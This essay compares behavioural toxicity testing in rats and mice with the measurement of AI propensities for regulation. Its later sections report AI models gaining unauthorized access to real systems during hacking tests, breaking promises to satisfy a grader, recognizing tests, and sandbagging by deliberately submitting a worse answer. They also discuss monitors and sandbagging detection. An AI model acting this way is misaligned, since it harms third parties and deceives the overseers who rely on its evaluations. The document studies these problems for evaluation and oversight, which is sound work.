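Agreement on individual effects was weaker. Moser and colleagues grouped the measures into six categories, such as activity and muscle function. After a single dose of acrylamide, one laboratory found significant effects in all six categories and another found none, although both used the same highest dose.

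Only one laboratory found clear effects after a single dose of toluene, a solvent. The organizers had chosen to give it by mouth at up to 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, a dose that Moser and colleagues think was probably too low. Other studies using similar tests have found effects when rats inhaled toluene. The organizers' choice, which applied to every laboratory, could therefore have led six of the seven with usable data to agree that toluene was harmless.

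Lead is one of the few chemicals with strong evidence of harm to children's brains, but in this study it mainly affected the rats' weight and temperature. Rats that survived the four-week study showed very few effects on behaviour. An adult rat given lead for four weeks is a poor model for a child, which is a good reason for a separate developmental test.

The study's task was also easier than a regulator's usual one. The highest single doses were close to the most that rats could survive, and some of the repeated doses killed every rat in the group. Regulators mostly look for the lowest harmful dose, where effects are small and noise matters more. None of the seven chemicals was harmless, so the study provides little evidence of how often the tests would raise a false alarm.

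A battery with many measures can easily raise false alarms. If a laboratory makes 30 independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 79% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95³⁰). Combining the measures into six categories reduces this to 26%. These figures are only a rough guide because the measures are not independent. The summary that closes *The IPCS Collaborative Study on Neurobehavioral Screening Methods* (1997) recommends this kind of grouping but warns that it may hide real effects. A chemical that changes only one measure in a category may not change the combined score enough to be detected. The summary still strongly supports using behavioural tests to identify hazards.

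### The same mice in three cities

Each laboratory in the IPCS study used its own rat strain and activity device, so stricter rules might have brought the results closer together. Crabbe, Wahlsten and Dudek (1999), in *Genetics of Mouse Behavior*, tested this idea in Albany, Edmonton and Portland. They studied eight strains of mice, with 128 mice in each laboratory, and matched the equipment, food, bedding, light cycle, ages and cage-changing days. All three laboratories began testing between 8:30 and 9:00 local time on 20 April 1998.

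They still got different results for most measures. These figures show how much of the variation between mice the strain or the laboratory would explain if it were the only factor in the study:

| Measure | Strain | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in an open area | 60% | 16% |
| Movement between the arms of a raised maze | 39% | 33% |
| Time in the maze's open arms, a measure of anxiety | 8% | 21% |
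| Alcohol drunk | 48% | No significant effect |
| Body weight | 41% | 20% |

Large differences between mouse strains appeared in Portland, Edmonton and Albany. In all three cities, for example, one strain drank far more alcohol than another. Smaller differences were less consistent. Compared with normal mice, mice that lacked a particular serotonin receptor were more active in the raised maze in Portland, about equally active in Edmonton, and if anything less active in Albany. A study run in only one of these cities could therefore have reached any of three conclusions about the gene, depending on the city.

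Crabbe and colleagues could not identify the cause. The tap water, humidity and people differed between the sites. The experimenter in Edmonton was highly allergic to mice and wore a respirator during every test. In a later lecture, *Genes, Environments, and Mouse Behavior*, Crabbe (2004) described another team's records of how quickly 8,034 mice pulled their tails out of hot water. The best predictor of a mouse's reaction time was which of 12 experimenters had tested it, slightly ahead of the mouse's strain.

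But some behaviour is stable across decades. Crabbe also compared strains tested for activity in 1953, 1968, 2002 and 2003. Each set of results accounted for about 90% of the differences between strains in a reference set from Edmonton. Brain weight was no more consistent, and one old set of brain data, covering only four strains, accounted for 23%. Body weight also differed between the three cities. Some behavioural measures are therefore more stable than some physical measures, so a regulator would have to judge each measure separately. MacKay and Anholt (2007) describe follow-up work in which differences between strains persisted across places and decades, but their size often depended on the laboratory.

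Hanno Würbel, a researcher on animal behaviour, argued in 2000 that findings like these do not call for even tighter rules, and he called the belief in ever stricter uniformity a "standardization fallacy". Suppose a chemical makes rats restless in bright light but has no effect in dim light. Laboratories that all had to use dim light would agree that the chemical was harmless. Their results would conflict if half of them used bright light, and someone might then discover why.

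Crabbe raises similar concerns that enforced standard conditions could hide real effects or lead researchers to pursue effects that occur only under those conditions. One compromise is to deliberately vary the conditions within each study, for example by testing half of each group in bright light. Everyone still uses the same method, and the result covers more than one setting. However, detecting an effect limited to one setting would require more animals, because only half of each group would show it.

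### Conflicting verdicts on the guideline

Makris and colleagues conclude that data from developmental neurotoxicity studies are "relevant and reliable" for assessing risks to people. An OECD expert group tasked with supporting guideline 426 wrote the review, and its members included scientists from EPA and two pesticide companies. They were well placed to know the evidence but had reasons to defend the test. PETA (2021), which campaigns against animal experiments, disagrees, arguing in a petition that nobody has ever properly validated any version of the protocol.

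Makris and colleagues partly disagree with PETA about what counts as validation. They rely on decades of studies of the individual tests, a kind of evidence that experts at the Washington meeting in 2000 accepted. They also list about 114 completed studies that used the American guideline or the OECD draft, but acknowledge that these were not a focused attempt to validate the protocol. A ring trial of the complete guideline would answer PETA more convincingly, but several laboratories would each have to raise 80 litters for every chemical.

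The OECD itself has become more critical. Its recent guidance on cell-based alternatives lists high variability and low precision among the animal studies' weaknesses. This is compatible with much of the earlier evidence, because laboratories can agree that a large dose of acrylamide damages nerves and still be unable to tell whether a small dose of a new pesticide makes young rats 15% less active.

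Makris and colleagues report that some critics say the tests miss problems with learning and the senses, while others say they produce too many false positives. Both complaints can be true, since a study with many noisy measures can raise a false alarm on one and overlook real harm on another.

Beronius and colleagues compared published studies of five chemicals with the guideline's criteria and asked outside experts for their views. The experts generally opposed giving laboratories fewer choices, because researchers need to design the most sensitive study for each chemical. They disagreed about whether to add tests of anxiety or sexual behaviour, and about how important it was to compare results with those of untreated animals from earlier studies. Beronius and colleagues therefore recommend better guidance on interpretation, more training and regular revision of the guideline. They also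 describe "massive gaps in knowledge" about normal brain development, which make strict criteria hard to write.

The experts' position would allow a company to choose among several valid tests, and the company could pick one that is unlikely to detect a problem with its product. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring the company to justify its choice before the study begins and to show, with a positive control, that the laboratory can detect the relevant kind of harm.

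### How much these studies affect pesticide limits

An imprecise test could still be worth keeping if it changes decisions. Makris and colleagues describe a March 2007 survey of EPA's pesticide office, which had considered developmental neurotoxicity studies for 58 pesticides. For eight of them (14%), officials had used the study to choose the harmful effect and dose behind a risk assessment. For four of those eight, the effects they chose included some that no other guideline study measures, such as changes in learning or the startle response.

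A later evaluation, published by Raffaele and colleagues in 2010, gave a higher figure. According to Beronius and colleagues, it covered nearly 70 pesticides and found that 40% of the studies had been used, or could be used in future, as a critical study in an EPA risk assessment. Because the 40% includes potential uses, it doesn't show that the test's influence had tripled in three years.

Some regulators also lower the permitted exposure when they have no developmental neurotoxicity data, by dividing it by an extra uncertainty factor. A company then has a reason to pay for the study even if nobody orders it to.

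### Why behaviour is harder to measure consistently

A guideline for acute toxicity can specify a single event to count, the death of the animal. Behaviour has no equivalent, because a nervous system does many things and a chemical may impair only one of them. The click test in the IPCS study, for example, could miss partial hearing loss even when a laboratory followed the procedure correctly. Some solvents destroy a rat's hearing in the middle frequencies, but the clicker produced a wide range of frequencies, so partly deaf rats could still react to it.

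Measuring behaviour can change it, unlike measuring body weight. In the IPCS study, untreated rats reared up less often at their second test than at their first, because the surroundings were no longer new to them. Some stopped entirely while others continued as before, so the differences between rats grew. A behavioural guideline therefore has to specify the order of the tests, the time between them and how much prior experience the rats have, and the three-city study suggests that even this may not be enough.

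Even a repeatable change may not be harmful. If a pesticide makes young rats 20% more active, they might be anxious, hyperactive or just livelier. In the IPCS study, significant increases in the rats' reactions to a touch or an approaching object were about as common as decreases. A regulator can treat any consistent change that grows with the dose as a warning. This is cautious, but it means that an official, rather than the laboratory, decides whether the change is harmful.

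A rat's behaviour is also hard to translate into the outcomes that parents care about, such as whether a child can read or concentrate. At an EPA workshop in Williamsburg in 1989, experts compared animal and human evidence on substances already known to harm children's brains, including alcohol, lead and methylmercury. They concluded that the American protocol would have identified all of them, although the main effects and the doses that caused them could differ between species. This is encouraging, but the experts knew in advance that these substances were harmful. For most other chemicals, including many pesticides, researchers have little human evidence to compare with the results from rats.

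### From behaviour to cells

Toxicologists have tried to measure the causes of abnormal behaviour instead of the behaviour itself. As the brain develops, early cells multiply, move into place and turn into neurons or supporting cells. The neurons then grow branches, form connections and begin to signal to each other. Scientists can now study each of these processes in a dish, often with human cells, and the OECD's guidance covers a battery of such tests. For example, a laboratory can grow a network of neurons on a plate of electrodes, add a chemical and record how the network's electrical activity changes.

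These cell tests avoid some of the difficulties of testing rats, and they are much faster. Cells do not get used to a room or react to a nervous experimenter, and software can count their branches the same way every time. Makris and colleagues called for screening tests of this kind in 2008, because thousands of chemicals lacked even basic toxicity data and the animal study was too slow and expensive to use on all of them.

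Tests on brain cells in a dish leave out most of the body. Parathion is a relatively weak poison until the liver converts it into a more dangerous substance, so a test on brain cells alone could underestimate its toxicity. Other chemicals reduce the supply of thyroid hormone, which a growing brain needs, without acting on brain cells directly. The placenta also lets some chemicals through to the fetus and holds others back. Toxicologists can correct for some of this with additional tests and computer models of how a chemical moves through the body, but each correction adds uncertainty.

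The new battery also needs something to compare its results with. Makris and colleagues expected the animal data to be vital for this, but if the animal test is imprecise, a disagreement between the two could come from an error in either. Human evidence is a better comparison in principle, but it is strong for only a few chemicals. A change in cells, like a change in a rat's activity, is also not necessarily harmful. If a chemical reduces the signals in a network of neurons by 20%, several laboratories may be able to confirm the figure, but someone still has to decide whether a child exposed to the chemical would be worse off.

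## Why AI propensities are harder to fix in a test protocol

Governments already want to know how AI models tend to behave, but no official document explains a standard way to measure this. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists a model's propensities as a possible source of systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. The law firm BCLP gives four of the Code's examples: "misalignment with human intent", "lack of performance reliability", "lawlessness" and "discriminatory bias".

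A developer that signs the Code of Practice has to consider these propensities when it assesses a model and, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, estimate the likelihood and severity of each systemic risk. Independent evaluators must also assess the model, unless it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is optional, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. But the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, and its powers include recalling a model.

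The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly left propensity evaluations out of its July 2026 guidance, though it may cover them later. A developer that signs the Code therefore has to estimate how likely "lawlessness" is to cause harm without an agreed method for measuring it.

### Three rates from one company's models

Lawlessness, like deception, is hard to divide into narrow hazards because almost any task gives a model a way to break a rule. Recent incidents with Anthropic's models show how much the choice of task matters.

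On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on a hacking test that required Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

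Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems belonging to third parties during hacking tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no other case as severe.

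| Where the evaluators looked | Runs or transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The UK institute's test of Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| Anthropic's first search | About 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Anthropic's widest search | About 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

These figures cover different models and tasks, and the two organizations counted somewhat different things, so none of them is a general rate at which Claude models break into outside systems. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to reach a real system. The usual statistics don't help much, because the 95% interval for 9 out of 43, about 11% to 35%, covers only repeats of the same test.

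It is also unclear how bad some of this behaviour was. In Anthropic's four cases, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a real company while thinking it is a practice target is a mistake, perhaps a careless one, but carrying on after realizing the target is real would be more worrying. A scoring rule for lawlessness would have to distinguish between the two, and the evaluators may have only the model's written reasoning as evidence.

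### An experiment on why a model behaves well

Even in a single setting, the same good behaviour can have different causes. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which a program called a grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. The model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it expects the grader to reward. As long as the grader rewards honesty, both kinds of model will behave honestly, and an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

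Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models, tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos and news articles, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They taught these claims through training because a model that reads them in its instructions may suspect a test.

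Each copy then received a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. To finish the task, it had to break the promise. The researchers tried this on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a single training run, with about 300 attempts behind each figure:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finished work | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
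|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Under a legal limit of 20%, one copy of the late version would pass and the other would fail, although they differ only in the documents they learned from. Neither copy is a released product, since this training run included no safety training. The pattern was similar in a second task, which put the model under pressure to falsify a regulatory report.

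The method also changes what it measures. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often than before, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. Strictly speaking, the two copies are also new test items.

In a larger experiment, the false beliefs concerned harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues made 36 altered copies of each of four versions of o3 and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, versions from later in training followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task, but smaller and less certain on two other sets, and the researchers don't know why.

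They therefore treat this tendency, which they call reward-seeking, as "a property of a model on a specified input distribution", meaning that it belongs to a model given a particular range of tasks. An official result would have to specify that range, just as the EU's entry for titanium dioxide had to specify the particle size.

### Models with a planted disposition

Laboratories that test rats' behaviour can check their methods with chemicals whose effects are known. AI evaluators have no agreed set of models with known bad dispositions to use as positive controls, but they can train their own. Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. A sound test should distinguish the three copies.

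The first version of their test failed this check. Its documents described the wishes of only one party, and the result was about the same whichever party it was. The models' written reasoning suggested why. One copy, trained to please OpenAI's leaders, learned that EU law required a certain programming style, concluded that the leaders would want to follow the law, and adopted the style. The researchers then rewrote the documents so that two parties always wanted opposite things. Without the controls, they might have published results from a test that didn't work.

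On short programming problems, the revised test identified the right party for all three copies. But on three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mostly to the copy rather than the test, because the original model already favoured the grader and this copy had learned its new disposition least well. They may be right, since the copy did favour users more than the original model had. Still, if the copy's disposition is in doubt, it can't serve as a control to establish whether the test works.

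The researchers also tried the test on two models that others had trained to cheat for reward. For gpt-oss-120b, the measured preference for the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the ordinary model to 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. The test detected the change in both models, but if a law set a limit of 30 points, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b would fail and the Kimi K2.5 trained to cheat would pass.

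Behavioural toxicologists have a similar problem with baselines, so each laboratory compares its exposed rats with its own untreated ones. An AI developer could likewise give evaluators an earlier version of the model for comparison. Evaluators could then see what later training had changed, but not whether the earlier version was safe.

Planted dispositions may also be easier to find than natural ones, because researchers know what they planted and roughly where it should appear. A disposition that arises by accident might appear only in situations that nobody thought to test.

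### Subjects that may recognize the test

According to the Network, a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests that it is being evaluated, so the results may not hold in real use. Toxicologists don't have to worry about this with rats. The Network advises evaluators to report any case in which a model mentions that it may be in a test.

Models don't always mention the grader when they aim their actions at it. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but aimed their final action at it in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of runs, the model aimed its final action at the grader without writing about it.

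They also cite a measurement Anthropic made while training Claude Opus 4.8. A monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the episodes sampled, even though neither the instructions nor the model's own writing mentioned one. The true share could be higher or lower, depending on how accurate the monitor is. Awareness of a grader is also not quite the same as recognizing a safety test. The Network describes measuring unspoken awareness as an open line of research.

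When a model is aware that it is being tested, a bad disposition can look like a good one. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decides to follow the users' preference because it expects graders to reward that choice. An evaluator who counted only the final action would record the model as loyal to users.

Many of the other difficulties also arise in animal tests, because an animal's behaviour depends on the setting and a change in it isn't always clearly harmful. But a rat can't guess that the laboratory is looking for a weak grip and hold on harder. People can guess what an experiment is for, so psychologists often hide its purpose. Hiding it from an AI model is more difficult, because the model may have learned from thousands of published papers how people test AI models.

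In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize the official emissions test and pollute less while it lasted. Researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but training could lead an AI model to recognize tests and behave differently during them even if nobody intended it.

### What 3,000 clean runs can rule out

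Suppose evaluators run a model 3,000 times and see no bad act. If the true rate were 0.1%, they would get this result about 5% of the time (0.999 to the power of 3,000), so the 95% upper bound on the rate is close to 0.1%. If people then use the model 10 million times, a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 bad acts. The test result is consistent with that number, but also with zero.

To lower the bound to 10 bad acts in 10 million uses, the evaluators would need 3 million runs with no bad acts. At $5 per run, that would cost $15 million, and long agent tasks could cost much more.

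The calculation also assumes that the test situations are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one use in 2,000 has some unusual feature, and the model behaves badly in 20% of those cases. It would then behave badly 1,000 times in 10 million uses. But if none of the test tasks has the feature, no number of runs will reveal the problem.

The evidence is also weaker if the model can recognise tests. Suppose it identifies 80% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 runs provide evidence about its usual behaviour, so the upper bound rises to 0.5%, or 50,000 bad acts. The evaluators would probably still report 0.1%, because they would have no reliable way to know how many runs the model had recognised.

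Toxicologists also have to find rare effects with few subjects, so they raise the dose. A chemical that harms one person in 10,000 at ordinary exposure would almost certainly look harmless in 50 rats at the same exposure. Laboratories therefore give the rats far more, and regulators extrapolate from the result to lower exposures. AI evaluators similarly strengthen the temptation, as in the task that a model could finish only by breaking a promise. But temptation has no unit like the milligram, so nobody knows how quickly the rate of bad acts falls as the temptation weakens. A model may also find it easier to recognize an extreme situation as a test.

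Even an accurate rate doesn't measure harm. Ten thousand broken promises about a file-editing tool might do almost no harm, while a single unauthorized change to a hospital's records could kill someone. To estimate severity, as the EU's Code calls for, a developer also needs to know what the model will have access to and how quickly someone would notice a bad act.

### Varied tasks, past use and internal signals

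Evaluators can reduce some of these uncertainties by testing a wider range of situations. If they run 300 tasks ten times each and see no bad behaviour, about 1% of situations could still trigger it, because they have tested only 300 situations. Using the same 3,000 runs on 3,000 different tasks would lower that to 0.1% for behaviour that a task triggers reliably. The evaluators could draw the tasks at random from records of real use, with personal details removed. This would probably also make the test harder to recognize. Such sampling would work best for ordinary misconduct, because the most dangerous opportunities are rare in these records.

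A model's record in use is also evidence. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotaging its developers' work or causing similar harm. METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that assessment and agreed in March, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests that a company can examine very large numbers of such records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and a Claude model then reviewed those. But the company's earlier search had missed some relevant transcripts, and a Claude model may have some of the same blind spots as the models it reviews.

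Evidence from a new model's use also comes too late to inform the decision to release it. Developers can draw on experience with earlier models, much as toxicologists use data on a chemically similar substance. This is reasonable if the new model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter, which is hard to establish when it is much more capable.

Researchers can also look inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5, whose internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier to cheat on and those that were harder. When the researchers suppressed the internal pattern associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This is better evidence than a correlation because it suggests the pattern helped cause the behaviour.

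Internal measurements of a model, like tests on brain cells in a dish, may be steadier than behaviour and harder for the subject to disguise. But someone still has to show, using models whose behaviour is already known, that a given signal predicts harmful behaviour. Outside evaluators would also need much deeper access than developers usually give them.

### Expert judgement without a protocol

For now, conclusions about serious misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, depend heavily on expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents its assessment as a chain of claims, one of which is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the way Anthropic trained the current models,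 and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic presents two of the four as making such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". No agreed rule determines how much each argument should count.

Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings was low. Its previous report had called the risk "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The change might reflect more dangerous models, better evidence or greater caution, and outsiders can't easily tell which without a fixed method.

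In October, METR examined that conclusion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or the training to make them behave well had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A toxicologist in the same position would accept that a substance is probably harmless while doubting that the test could have detected a poison.

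METR had already raised this doubt in its March review. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, partly because the model might have recognized them as tests.

METR's October review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic did not veto the review or redact any of it, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. But Anthropic had the right to do both, and a chemical company has no such power over what a GLP inspector reports to the government.

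A review like this can be more informative than a score, because reviewers can accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the reasoning behind it. But another team might have weighed the same evidence differently, and no ring trial has measured how much such teams disagree. METR has begun to compare companies in a pilot exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the misalignment risks of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

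Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that the field is ready for formal verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are too imprecise to check, and wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can judge the risk and the investigators.

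This approach would give regulators more evidence but no pass mark. That is a drawback for the European Commission, which may have to decide whether a signatory has done enough. But a pass mark based on current tests could be worse, because it would give developers a reason to train their models to do well on those particular tests.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

METR's October conclusion depended mainly on the models' limited abilities, so it is only as good as the evidence about those abilities. Some of that evidence comes from capability evaluations, which a model's propensities can also distort. A model that sandbags, or deliberately does worse than it could, would get a misleadingly low score on a test for dangerous abilities. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes.

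Anthropic has already documented a small example of deliberate underperformance, according to Højmark and colleagues. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". Cheating can also inflate scores. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

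Evaluators have more ways to investigate underperformance than to rule out a bad propensity. One successful attack proves that a model can attack, so they can keep trying to elicit one. For example, they can briefly train the model further on the task and check whether its score rises more than so little training would normally explain. They can also test their own methods with positive controls, by giving a team several models under code names, some trained to underperform, and counting how many of those the team identifies.
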